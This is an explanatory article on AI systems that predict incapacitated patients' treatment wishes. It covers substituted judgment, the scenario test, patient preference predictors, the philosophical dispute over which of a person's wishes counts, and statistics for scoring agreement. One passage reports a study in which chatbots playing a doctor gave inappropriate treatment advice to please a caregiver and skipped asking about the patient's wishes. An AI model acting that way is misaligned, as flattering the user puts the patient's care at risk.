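# Measuring whether an AI proxy's decisions match the wishes of the person it represents

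## What is an AI proxy, and how is it tested?

An AI proxy is an AI system that makes or recommends decisions for a person who cannot make them. Most of what researchers know about such systems comes from medicine, particularly decisions near the end of life.

In a hypothetical case, a 74-year-old woman is unconscious in intensive care after a stroke. Her heart may stop, and the doctors want to decide beforehand whether to attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the chest compressions and electric shocks that can restart a heart. She left no written instructions, but two years ago she answered forty questions on a tablet about what she would put up with to live longer, such as a feeding tube, a nursing home, or no longer recognising her children. The hospital has an AI system trained on her answers, and it predicts that she would refuse CPR. Her son thinks she would want the doctors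 to try. Researchers have built early versions of such a system.

The woman is the principal, the person whose wishes the proxy should carry out. Her son is a surrogate, a human, usually a relative, who decides for an incapacitated person. Incapacity means being unable to understand, weigh or communicate a particular decision. It depends on the decision as well as the person, so somebody with moderate dementia may be unable to weigh a decision about heart surgery but able to say who should visit.

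An advance directive, a document stating the treatment a person would want if they became unable to decide, might have spared the son and the doctors some of this. *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) traces such formal planning to a 1967 proposal. By 1986, 41 US states had passed laws on living wills, the first advance directives, but doctors were finding these documents too vague or too specific to guide care. Only about 30% of US adults do any advance care planning, and cases like that of the woman in intensive care are common. David Wendler, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, told the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that by current estimates someone other than the patient makes more than 75% of end-of-life decisions, and that perhaps 20% of people have named a surrogate in advance.

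Her son has two standards to follow. Under substituted judgment, a surrogate decides as the person would have decided if able. When nobody knows what the person would have wanted, the surrogate uses the best-interests standard and chooses what is best for the person now (Ahmad, 2025, *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*). An interview in the Harvard Gazette (2025) discusses patients with no family and no directive. The care team may reason that someone who always avoided hospitals would not have sought treatment now, but it has to remember how much of that is assumption.

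The ranking of the two standards gives an AI prediction more weight than it might seem to have. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* sets such a prediction against the judgment of a patient's family, and raises the concern that a clinical team might feel bound by the prediction, because courts have put substituted judgment ahead of best interests wherever it is available. Without the software, doctors who knew nothing of the woman's wishes would fall back on her best interests. With it, they have something that looks like evidence of what she would have chosen. (Predictions could also feed into a best-interests decision, as Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose.)

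### Why the person's own word is the standard

If a doctor and a program had disagreed about whether the woman had suffered a stroke, a brain scan would have shown which was right, but no scan can show whether she should have CPR. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that many such cases have no single medically superior option. The choice depends on how the patient would weigh, say, a longer life against a better one. If one treatment were clearly best, doctors could give it without a prediction. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a paper on AI agents in advance care planning, uses the common term "preference-sensitive" for decisions that depend on the patient's values.

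James Weinstein, a surgeon and former chief executive of Dartmouth Health, thinks this marks a limit for AI. In *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer*, Weinstein (2026) writes that software can calculate the probabilities but cannot determine what they mean to a particular person. That seems right as far as it goes. An AI proxy works around the limit by trying to predict what the person herself would say they mean, so only she can say whether it succeeded. She would not have the same authority if she disagreed with her own brain scan. If 95 in 100 people would refuse CPR in her condition but she says she wants it, a proxy that predicted a refusal made a mistake.

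The person being represented may have said different things at different times, and people disagree about which of those statements should count. The usual test avoids this dispute by treating the answers she gives at one chosen time, while she is well, as the correct ones.

### The scenario test

Researchers used this test on relatives long before anyone tried it on AI. It has four steps.

1. The researchers write scenarios. Each one describes a state of health and a possible treatment, usually with some indication of the chances, and stipulates that the person can no longer decide.
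2. They put the scenarios to the principal, who is well enough to answer, and record each answer. This is the principal's prior choice.
3. They put the same scenarios to the proxy, human or AI, which has to predict the principal's answers without seeing them.
4. They count the matches. The share of decisions on which the two agree is the agreement rate.

So if the AI system gives the woman's own answer in 15 scenarios out of 20, its agreement rate is 75%.

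*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reproduces a typical scenario. You have had a major stroke and are in a coma, on a breathing machine. After a few months, the doctor thinks you are unlikely to wake. If the doctor had asked whether to revive you if your heart stopped, what would you have told the doctor to do? The past tense is odd but apt, because a person in a coma can't answer and the question is meant for an imagined earlier self who still could.

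The three drew on a review of 16 studies of this kind, which presented 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and collected 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates' answers matched the patients' about 68% of the time. More than nine in ten of the scenarios involved a treatment needed to save or sustain life, so the method has mostly been tested on questions like the one about CPR. It has been tested much less on other decisions, such as where an incapacitated person should live.

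Keeping the proxy blind in step three is easy with a relative, because the researchers can question the relative separately. With an AI system, the developers have to keep the test scenarios and near-copies of them out of its training data. If one of the woman's forty tablet answers was about CPR in a coma, a match on the stroke scenario shows little more than that the system can look up an answer.

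A better test than imagined situations would compare the proxy's decision with what the patient wants while incapacitated. Shalowitz and colleagues considered this test but rejected it because "there is no way to determine" what the patient wants then. Earp and colleagues, who prefer to speak of the wishes the patient held when last able to decide, describe the obstacles. There may be no record of what the patient thought, and the patient cannot confirm anything now. If the doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, no confirmation will ever come. A patient who recovers may not give the answer they would have given before falling ill, since a grave illness can change what a person cares about. Switching to the best-interests standard does not help, and neither does trusting a particular relative or tool.

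Earp and colleagues instead recommend comparing the AI system with other ways of predicting the woman's answers. Her son, her doctor, a statistical rule and the AI system can all be given the same twenty scenarios, to see which comes closest to her own answers. This is a reasonable use of an imperfect test, though it may favor the son. Shalowitz and colleagues suspected that relatives predict better in scenarios than in a real emergency, when they have to take in the medical facts while frightened and grieving. Software doesn't have that difficulty, so if it ties with the son on the scenarios, it could still do better than him in a real emergency, but this is a guess that testing more scenarios will not confirm.

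### From survey tables to personal models

The 2007 paper proposed a tool that Shalowitz and colleagues called a population-based treatment indicator. Their example is a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. The doctor enters the man's characteristics and condition, and a database returns the share of similar people who would want antibiotics. If 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse them in that condition, the doctor has strong evidence that this man would too.

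The data for anything so fine-grained did not exist, so the version they tested treated all Americans alike. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse. The rule was based on surveys such as one in which 75% of 1,311 adults said that they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no hope of recovery. The rule was crude, but it did about as well as relatives on the same scenarios. For a permanent coma, it was always wrong about the minority who would want treatment.

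Wendler and his fellow bioethicist Annette Rid later developed the idea into the patient preference predictor, or PPP. Large surveys would ask people how they would want doctors to treat them in hypothetical situations, and the tool would use the links between their answers and their demographic traits to predict a given patient's wishes. Much of the criticism was that even a predictor more accurate than any relative would fail to respect the patient as someone with reasons of her own, because it worked from other people's answers.

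In 2020, McElfresh and colleagues illustrated their concern with an imagined product called CareDecider. A woman in a coma after a car accident has almost no chance of cognitive recovery, and her doctor consults the software about artificial feeding. When she made her profile, she wrote that she was strongly religious. In the database, 97% of strongly religious patients want life-sustaining treatment whatever the circumstances. Combining this with some other factors, the software reports with 94% confidence that she wants it too. She may well want it, but the 94% figure depends heavily on what other religious people said.

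Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized patient preference predictor, the P4, to try to meet the objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). A P4 would be a large language model, already trained on general text, that developers "fine-tune" by training it further on material from one person, such as past treatment decisions, interviews, health records and perhaps emails. It could then give the patient's own reasons for a choice. In one of their illustrations, the software predicts that a man called John would refuse life support and cites a 1990 email in which he wrote that he would never want to live on like a friend's father, who was unable to communicate after a stroke. Rid and Wendler, whose PPP had drawn the objection, were among the researchers who proposed the P4.

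It is unclear whether the personal material would drive the predictions. Starke and Jox warned that a fine-tuned model might revert to the opinion most common in its original training text, even for a patient who held the opposite one. Earp and colleagues answer that this is a technical problem that depends on how developers fine-tune the model, and that the way to find out is to build one. Their answer is fair, but it still requires a test that can distinguish a model of John from a model of the average person.

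Starke and Jox later built their own predictor, using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents it as the first proof of concept of a PPP based on machine learning. Earp and colleagues call it "P4-like", but the label is loose because the predictor did not use the method they have in mind, which is to fine-tune a language model on one person's material. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025), an article in *Critical Care*, describes the development of PPPs as a race toward more complex models, based on the assumption that more data and better methods will bring predictions closer to patients' unknown wishes.

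### What is in use at the end of 2026

No hospital appears to be using an AI proxy for incapacitated patients. Ahmad wrote in October 2025 that such systems had not reached clinical practice, for both ethical and technical reasons. As of their April 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues had not yet completed or formally tested a detailed prototype of their own proxy, the Personalised Patient Preference Predictor (P4). Funer and Hempeler's *From Inferring Preferences to Enabling Choice*, also from 2026, mentions initial studies of technical feasibility, but favours spending the money on helping people write advance directives. At the National University of Singapore, where Earp works, a team is extending an early prototype as a proof of concept. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes it as a "patient co-pilot" that learns a person's priorities from scenarios and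 shows which values underlie each recommendation. One aim is to help people who are growing old alone.

AI is entering the care of seriously ill people in other ways. The programme for *AI and Human Connection in Serious Illness Care* (2026), a pair of National Academies webinars held in October, lists software that identifies patients who might benefit from palliative care, tools that interact directly with patients, and AI built into clinical appointments. The list does not include AI surrogates, which proves little by itself but is consistent with the other evidence.

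Most of the proposers also would not hand the decision over to the system. Shalowitz and colleagues saw three possible roles for their indicator: informing the surrogate, replacing the surrogate, or deciding only for people who had chosen it in advance. Earp and colleagues want the P4 to work alongside relatives and doctors in most cases. The hypothetical CareDecider goes furthest, since its users sign a legal form that names the software as their proxy.

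The son in the opening case could instead put his question to an ordinary chatbot. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) gives some idea of what might happen. The study generated conversations in which a caregiver asks an AI model, in the role of a doctor or a vet, about somebody else's treatment. It kept the facts about the patient fixed and varied what the caregiver wanted and how the caregiver put it. When the caregiver favoured an inferior option, the models switched from appropriate to inappropriate advice substantially more often than they did after a neutral follow-up question. They also often went ahead without asking what the patient would prefer. The son's chatbot would not be an AI proxy in the sense used here, because it would have only his account and not the principal's own answers.

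## Which of a person's wishes should the proxy match?

The woman in intensive care is unconscious, so she has no current wishes that could conflict with the answers she gave on her tablet. Substituted judgment suits patients like her best, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*. Dementia is a harder case because a person can lose the ability to weigh a medical decision years before she stops enjoying things and wanting more of them.

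Suppose Ruth, at 68, tells researchers what treatment she would want in a set of scenarios. In one, she has advanced dementia, needs help with everything, no longer knows her family and has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. She refuses the antibiotics because, she says, she would be frightened all day and looking after her would wear her daughter out. Eleven years later, she has advanced dementia and pneumonia. She isn't frightened. She hums along to the radio, likes her food and brightens when her daughter comes in, though she can't say who the visitor is. Her daughter is coping with the caregiving, but Ruth's AI proxy recommends withholding antibiotics.

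Whether the proxy is right depends on which of Ruth's wishes it has to match. There are at least five candidates.

| Target | What counts as the right answer | "No antibiotics" for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Prior choice | The answer she gave to this scenario while well | Match |
| Values-based choice | The option that best fits the values she stated while well, given the facts as they are now | Probably a miss |
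| Hypothetical choice | What she would choose now if she were briefly able to decide and fully informed | Unclear |
| Present wishes | What she seems to want now, judging by her words and behaviour | Probably a miss |
| Retrospective consent | What she would approve afterwards if she regained the ability to decide | Unclear |

The values-based choice differs from Ruth's prior choice because the reasons she gave for it no longer apply. If she had said that life without her intellect would be degrading however pleasant it felt, her values would still support refusing. A bare "no" on a form wouldn't show which reason she had. A proxy also can't safely infer choices from broad values. In *Value Placed on Comfort vs Life Prolongation*, a survey of dialysis patients, an estimated 78% of those who would value comfort over longer life still said they would want CPR. They may have had different states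 of health in mind for the two questions, but a proxy given only their preference for comfort could easily have been wrong about CPR.

Present wishes need interpretation too. Ruth has not asked for antibiotics and doesn't know what they are. Her daughter infers from the humming that she would like to go on living. If Ruth spat out the tablets, she might want to die, or she might dislike the taste.

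*The Substituted Judgment Standard* (Broström, 2007) distinguishes two versions of retrospective consent, one based on what a patient will approve and the other on what she would approve if she had the chance. Broström knew of nobody who had seriously worked out such a standard. Only the second version applies to Ruth, because she is not going to recover. Retrospective consent makes more sense for somebody whose incapacity is temporary.

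In practice, researchers nearly always use the prior choice. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed 34 articles and found no definition of agreement between patient and relative that applied beyond a single study. Of the 26 articles on how well relatives predict the patient's wishes, 25 relied on the patient's answers to vignettes or a structured questionnaire. One team asked about values and found that relatives could generally tell which ones mattered to the person with cognitive impairment, but underrated the importance of 16 of the 24.

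Choosing which wishes a proxy should match doesn't settle how it should work them out. Broström distinguishes using a standard to judge decisions from using it to make them. "Decide as you would for yourself" is a poor standard for judging a surrogate's decision, but it could be a useful rule of thumb for a son deciding for a mother he resembles. Similarly, developers can train a proxy on whatever helps, including other people's answers, but they still have to say what standard they will evaluate it against and why.

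### Dworkin's argument for the earlier choice

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known defence of the prior choice. His *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986) argues roughly as follows.

1. People have a right to make decisions about their own lives, and the point of the right is to let them live by their own convictions.
2. The years with dementia are part of the same life. Someone who cares about the shape of her life as a whole therefore has reason to care how it ends.
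3. A decision about those years stands unless the person revokes it while she still has the general capacity to direct her life by a coherent set of values.
4. A person with serious dementia has lost that capacity, so nothing she says or does now can revoke the decision.
5. Her earlier decision therefore governs, even if it goes against what she wants today.

Much depends on the first premise. Dworkin rejects the common alternative, that people have a right to decide because they are usually the best judges of their own interests, since we also respect choices that people know to be bad for them. We let people smoke who wish they didn't, and we let a patient turn down treatment so that somebody else can have it. If the alternative were correct, Ruth's answer at 68 would carry little weight, because people are not good judges of circumstances they have never been in.

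Dworkin's example for the third premise is a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If he begs while sane, Dworkin would give him the blood, because the man has changed his mind and is entitled to. But if the accident that made the transfusion necessary has also deranged him when he begs, and he would be appalled to learn of the transfusion once he recovered, Dworkin thinks that giving it would violate his autonomy. The plea is the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in whether he is still in charge of his life when he makes it.

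Dworkin admits that the conclusion is austere. It applies to a patient with dementia who pleads for treatment, as well as to one who seems content. Doctors may be unable to refuse such a plea, and they may have good humane reasons to give in, but on this view doing so would override the patient's autonomy.

### Objections on behalf of the present patient

Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, denies that the earlier decision has this authority over the present. A surrogate decides for the present patient and can affect only what happens from now on. Withholding antibiotics would deprive Ruth, now 79, of her radio without benefiting the person she was at 68. Dresser also questions whether the two are the same person. If dementia has destroyed the memories and character that made Ruth who she was, her directive starts to look like one person's instructions about another's death. In practice, Dresser's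 position is fairly moderate. *Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser, 1995) argues that carers should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

Dworkin answers the point about time in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Experiential interests, which are interests in having enjoyable experiences, do lapse. There is no point in giving a grown woman the dolls she wanted when she was six. But people also have critical interests, which are interests in having the things they value come about, whether or not they are there to notice. A sailor who loved his wooden boat has an interest in its survival even after his death. If Ruth thought dementia an indignity, sparing her more of it is good for her, even though she no longer minds. Dworkin's own example was Margo, a woman with dementia who was plainly enjoying herself. *Personhood, Critical Interests,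 and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* recounts his view that it would be cruel to put her through a stage of life she had not wanted.

His answer on identity is less developed. He holds that a person survives even the most serious dementia, and concedes that many of his conclusions would fail if this were false.

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska challenges the fourth premise instead, disputing both that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests and that they have lost the capacity for autonomy. That capacity, as Dworkin describes it, has two parts, holding convictions and acting on them, and Alzheimer's disease can destroy one without the other. A woman who has lost her short-term memory may still believe that family comes first but be unable to arrange a visit to her sister. Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*,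 describes a patient who has lost all sense of having a whole life, with a past and a future, but still cares deeply about certain things. Jaworska argues that a person who can still value things has interests that ought to govern her care, and that her surrogate should do the planning she can't manage.

It isn't obvious that Ruth qualifies, since brightening at a visitor may be simple pleasure. The case would be stronger if she fretted when her daughter looked tired, or insisted on sharing her biscuits because one ought to share. Seana Shiffrin would require less, since she thinks the ability to make choices and exercise a will already deserves protection. Jaworska argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that even when patients can no longer value anything, their interest in staying alive can outweigh the earlier person's interest in how her life story ends, because a few years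 of senility can do only limited damage to a life that otherwise went well.

Dworkin's argument is most convincing when the person really did decide about the situation that has come about. He requires this himself: the patient must have made an actual decision that contemplated her present circumstances. Ruth's scenario mentioned the dementia and the pneumonia but not the radio, and she answered on the assumption that she would be miserable. It is doubtful, even on Dworkin's terms, that she ever decided about the life she now has. The people who write scenarios could deal with much of this by adding a sentence saying that the patient seems happy. Someone who still refused would have made a choice that Dworkin could defend. (She might yet feel differently when the time came, which is a separate problem.)

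The same requirement creates a problem for AI proxies. Dworkin held that a guess about what a patient would have chosen, however well it fits her habits, lacks the authority of a choice and can serve only as evidence about her best interests. An AI system that predicts Ruth's answer to a scenario she never saw is making such a guess. Even the answers she gave on the tablet are not quite decisions, unless she understood that doctors might act on them.

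Jaworska's view makes a test hard to design for a different reason. The right answer depends on whether Ruth can still value things at 79, and nobody could have put that in the answer key when she was 68.

### What would she choose if she could?

Strict substituted judgment aims at the choice the patient would make now if able. Bioethicists disagree about how this relates to an advance directive. Broström reports that some put a clear earlier decision first. Others treat the directive as evidence of what the patient would choose now, and would set it aside if that evidence were out of date.

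Courts faced this question in nineteenth-century lunacy cases. When relatives asked for a share of the surplus income of someone who had lost the ability to manage his affairs, judges asked whether he would have given it to them had he been of sound mind. Broström notes that the courts wavered between asking what this particular man would have done and what any reasonable person in his position would have done.

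It is hard to say what the imagined, capable patient is like. Nagasawa's *Proxy Consent and Counterfactuals* discusses the case of Brother Joseph Fox, an 83-year-old member of a religious order who suffered massive brain damage during a hernia operation in 1979 and never regained consciousness. Fox had agreed with a papal statement that doctors may withdraw a respirator only from a patient who is deeply unconscious and beyond hope. The trial judge asked what Fox would choose if he became competent for a moment, and concluded that Fox would stop the respirator. The philosopher Edward Wierenga objected that a competent Fox would be conscious, and so would not meet his own condition for stopping it.

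In the earlier case of Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a vegetative state, the New Jersey Supreme Court had imagined the patient "miraculously lucid for an interval", with her prognosis unchanged. This approach doesn't solve the problem with the Fox ruling, because a man who had just woken by a miracle might ask his doctors to wait for another.

Nagasawa's solution separates the person who chooses from the person who is ill. It uses the nearest possible world in which Fox can decide, meaning the imaginary situation most like the real one apart from that change. The Fox in that world decides about the Fox in ours, so the chooser is awake while the patient is still unconscious, and the contradiction disappears. Nagasawa thinks the solution fails only for people who were never competent, such as John Storar, a 52-year-old man with terminal cancer and a mental age of about 18 months. Storar had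 never made a reasoned decision, so there is no basis for imagining what he would choose if he were capable.

Ruth's case suggests that the problem also arises for people who were competent for most of their lives, because we still have to choose which competent version of her to consult. One version has the outlook she had at 68 and no memory of the years since. She looks at the woman by the radio and refuses the antibiotics. Another remembers living through those years with little fear, and she may well accept. Both can reason, and doctors have told both of them the medical facts. Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007), in *What the patient would have decided*, object more generally that substituted judgment does not specify how competent we should imagine the patient to be, or what else about her we should hold fixed.

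The problem is logical as well as practical. On the philosopher David Lewis's account, "if Ruth could choose, she would refuse" is true only if she refuses in all the nearest possible worlds where she can choose. If the two versions of Ruth are equally near, and one refuses while the other accepts, then "she would refuse" and "she would accept" are both false. A researcher who marks the proxy right or wrong on that scenario is therefore comparing its decision with an answer the researcher made up.

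A sceptic of substituted judgment might conclude that there is no fact about what the person would have chosen. I think the best published reply is to stop relying on that imagined choice altogether.

Egonsson (2010), in *Some comments on the substituted judgement standard*, would have the surrogate infer what Ruth actually thought about such decisions, rather than what she would decide. This question about the past can have an answer even when it is hard to find. A surrogate for Fox, for example, could draw on his discussions of the Quinlan case with members of his community. Earp and colleagues, whose P4 has a similar target, would still ask about the patient's present attitudes, because these are clues to her earlier ones and may deserve consideration in their own right.

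Under this reply, a surrogate has nothing to find if the patient never thought about the matter, and Ruth's daughter still doesn't learn what Ruth would have made of her own contentment. But the sceptic also claims too much. A devout Jehovah's Witness who had refused blood all his adult life would refuse it again in almost any way we might imagine him restored to competence. Researchers could test for wishes this firm by asking about each scenario twice, once as it stands and once supposing that the person remembers being content. If the two answers are the same, the proxy has a stable wish to match, but if they differ, matching one of them shows little.

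### People with no settled wish, and people who allow leeway

Some people have not formed a wish that a proxy could match. *Nurse-led advance care planning with older people who have end-stage kidney disease* reports on the plans of 17 patients. They could speak in broad terms, saying for instance that they wanted to continue with dialysis, but many could not say what they would want in specific hypothetical circumstances, as the scenario test requires.

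When a principal has no firm view on some scenarios, the same proxy's score depends on whether the form allows "unsure" and how the researchers count that answer. Suppose she has firm views on eight of ten scenarios, and the proxy matches all eight. If she has to tick yes or no, she ticks at random on the other two, and the proxy matches one of them on average, which gives it 90%. If she can tick "unsure" but the proxy must answer yes or no, it misses both and gets 80%. If the researchers throw out the unsure answers, it gets 100%.

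Researchers sometimes count "unsure" as a definite answer. For several comparisons, the dialysis survey grouped unsure patients with those who would value a longer life. That may be sensible in a survey, but in an answer key it would record patients who don't know what they want as wanting treatment.

Relatives can be unsure too. In a study of 2,750 couples that Clayton and colleagues summarise, the surrogates predicted wrongly in 12% to 22% of cases and were uncertain in another 11% to 16%, leaving an accuracy of 62% to 77%. By this measure, a husband who admits that he doesn't know scores the same as one who confidently gives the wrong answer. But the admission is much more useful to the doctor, who then knows to ask somebody else.

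Other people have a clear wish but are willing to let someone depart from it. Sehgal and colleagues (1992), in *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?*, asked 150 patients whether they would want to continue dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease, and how much leeway they would give a surrogate to override that choice. Of these patients, 39% would give no leeway, 19% a little, 11% a lot and 31% complete leeway, so about three in five did not want their choice to be strictly binding. In the nurse-led study, eight patients were content to trust their family and the medical staff to decide in their best interests.

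If Ruth had refused antibiotics but added that her daughter could decide otherwise, a decision to treat her would be within her instructions, but the scenario test would count it as an error. A proxy that repeated the refusal would get a perfect score, even though it ignored the authority Ruth gave her daughter.

Researchers could record how much leeway the principal allows on each choice. If she allows none, any mismatch is an error. If she allows complete leeway, either answer is acceptable, so the scenario can't separate a good proxy from a bad one and shouldn't be scored. If she allows some leeway, whether a little or a lot, a yes-or-no score doesn't work, because somebody has to judge whether the proxy had a good enough reason to depart from her stated choice. The leeway may also depend on who the proxy is. A woman who would happily let her daughter overrule her might want software to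 follow her instructions to the letter, so the form should ask about each separately.

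## How is agreement calculated, and what can a single figure hide?

The agreement rate is easy to calculate and understand, and most studies of relatives report it. But a proxy can reach a high rate without any information about the person it represents, and two proxies with the same rate can make very different mistakes.

### A stroke study with 200 pairs

Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, interviewed 200 patients in a Michigan emergency department, none of them there for a stroke, and a relative or friend whom each had picked as surrogate. The surrogate left the area while the patient made choices about four imagined strokes. The surrogate then heard the same four scenarios, made a choice in each, and rated how sure they were that the patient had chosen the same thing. (The wording was identical for both, so some surrogates may have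 answered for themselves.)

The choice in the first scenario was between tPA, a clot-dissolving drug, and no treatment. In 191 pairs both people chose the drug, and in one pair both refused it. In four pairs only the patient wanted it, and in another four only the surrogate did. That makes 192 matches out of 200, or 96%.

However, 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug. Answering yes for everybody would have matched the wishes of 97.5% of them, slightly more than their relatives and friends did.

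Kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, tries to allow for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the two sides would match if each kept its own share of yes answers but their answers were unrelated. Here each side chose the drug 97.5% of the time. By chance, both would say yes in 0.975 × 0.975 = 95.06% of pairs and no in 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.06%, which adds up to 95.1%. Kappa is therefore (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so the surrogates got less than a fifth of the way from chance to perfect. The rule that always answers yes has a kappa of exactly 0.

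### Is a low kappa the surrogates' fault or the formula's?

Bryant and colleagues chose kappa as their main outcome and expected it to be about 0.5. It came out between −0.02 and 0.18, and they concluded that it did not adequately reflect how well the pairs agreed. They attributed this to the "kappa paradox", in which kappa is low despite a high agreement rate because nearly everyone gives the same answer.

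Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, illustrate the arithmetic behind the paradox with two raters whose answers are unrelated. If each says yes half the time, they agree on 50% of cases. If each says yes 70% of the time, they agree on 58%, and at 90% they agree on 82%. As the answers become more lopsided, the margin between chance and perfect agreement shrinks, and each mismatch removes a larger share of it. In the first stroke scenario, that margin is about ten pairs, and the eight mismatches remove most of it.

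Statisticians disagree about whether this is a defect. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* treats it as one, warns that the paradox tends to appear once more than 60% of cases have the same answer, and recommends a different statistic. Three of the four stroke scenarios exceed that threshold. Vach and Gerke think kappa is working as it should. If two raters each say yes in 90% of cases, they must agree on at least 80% of them, so 80% agreement is the worst possible result for them but a decent one for raters who split their answers evenly.

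de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, argue that the two figures answer different questions. In their made-up example, two rheumatologists look at 46 pairs of X-rays for signs of worsening joint damage and agree on 38. Kappa is 0.45 if they see worsening in 80% of patients but 0.63 if they see it in 37%, although they disagree equally often. A doctor who wants to know how likely a colleague is to reach the same diagnosis needs the agreement rate. Kappa shows how well the raters tell patients apart, which depends on how much the patients differ.

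This distinction settles most of the dispute for AI proxies. For a doctor about to give tPA to an unconscious man, 96% is a fair estimate of how likely the man would have been to agree. The figure is almost no help to a developer who wants to know whether training a model on the man's emails improved its predictions. Starke and Jox worried that a personalised model might fall back on the most common opinion. A model that always did so could still have a high agreement rate, but its kappa on any one scenario would be zero.

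*High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1, a statistic developed by Kilem Gwet. It has the same form as kappa but replaces expected agreement with 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two sides' shares of yes answers. Gwet assumed that raters guess by tossing a coin in some cases and know the answer in the rest. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports his objection that kappa can put chance agreement anywhere up to 100%, when it should never exceed 50%. For the first stroke scenario, 2π(1 − π) is 4.9% and AC1 is 0.96.

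AC1 avoids the paradox, but it can be misleadingly high. On the same patients, the rule that answers yes for everybody has an AC1 of 0.97, slightly higher than the surrogates'. Vach and Gerke calculate that even with the lowest possible agreement, their two raters would have an AC1 of 0.76, compared with a kappa of −0.11. AC1 also makes weak results sound better. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one set of psychiatric ratings has a kappa of 0.565, which is "moderate" on a popular scale, and an AC1 of 0.757, which would be "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using the scale for AC1 at all, because it was written for kappa.

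Balanced accuracy is more useful here. It averages the proxy's accuracy for people who wanted treatment and its accuracy for people who refused it. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing AI models that grade other models' answers. They point out that kappa measures consistency between two raters, which is irrelevant when one of them supplies the correct answers. The scenario test treats the principal's answers as correct, so their argument applies to it too. In the first stroke scenario, the surrogates were right about 191 of the 195 patients who wanted tPA (98%) and one of the five who refused it (20%), which averages to 59%, compared with 50% for always answering yes.

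| Choice offered | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | 96% | 0.18 | 0.96 | 59% |
| tPA or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 0.07 | 0.85 | 53% |
| tPA or a trial with fixed 50:50 assignment | 74% | 0.11 | 0.63 | 55% |
| tPA or a trial that assigns more people to whichever treatment is doing better | 49% | −0.02 | −0.01 | 49% |

(Bryant and colleagues give the second AC1 as 0.87, but their counts work out at 0.85. The balanced accuracies also come from their counts.)

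Agreement falls by half from the top of the table to the bottom, while balanced accuracy stays close to chance. Surrogates had little ability in any of the four scenarios to tell which patients would want what. Bryant and colleagues concluded that surrogates predict well for standard treatments and less well for research, but surrogates matched more often on standard treatments mainly because nearly all the patients gave the same answer.

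Balanced accuracy also has a weakness, because half of the figure can depend on very few people. Only five patients refused tPA. If one more surrogate had been right about a refusal, balanced accuracy would have risen from 59% to 69%, while the agreement rate would have risen from 96% to 96.5%. A study should therefore print the four counts, which take up one line and let readers calculate whichever statistic they prefer.

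### Two proxies with the same score and opposite errors

Suppose 50 of 100 people want CPR and 50 refuse it. Proxy A is right about everyone who wants it but wrongly predicts yes for 20 of those who refuse. Proxy B is right about everyone who refuses but wrongly predicts no for 20 of those who want it. Both have an agreement rate of 80%, a kappa of 0.60, an AC1 of 0.62 and a balanced accuracy of 80%. Doctors who followed A would resuscitate 20 people against their wishes, while doctors who followed B would let 20 people die without the CPR they wanted.

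To tell A from B, someone has to put a cost on each kind of error:

expected loss per decision = (C<sub>T</sub> × T + C<sub>W</sub> × W) / N

T is the number of people treated against their wishes, and W is the number denied treatment they wanted. C<sub>T</sub> and C<sub>W</sub> are the penalties for one error of each kind, and N is the number of decisions. If wrongly withholding CPR is five times as bad as wrongly giving it, A's loss is 0.2 and B's is 1.0. If wrongly giving it is three times as bad, A's loss is 0.6 and B's is 0.2. The agreement rate weights both errors equally.

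Ahmad argues that developers should train the system with a heavier penalty for a mistaken do-not-resuscitate recommendation than for a mistaken recommendation to treat, because the first can be irreversible, whereas doctors and relatives can still review the second. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Cruzan v. Director* (1990). Nancy Cruzan was in a persistent vegetative state, and her parents wanted to stop her tube feeding. The majority allowed Missouri to require clear and convincing evidence that she would have wanted this. If the feeding wrongly continued, new evidence of her wishes might emerge or medicine might advance, but nobody could correct a mistaken withdrawal.

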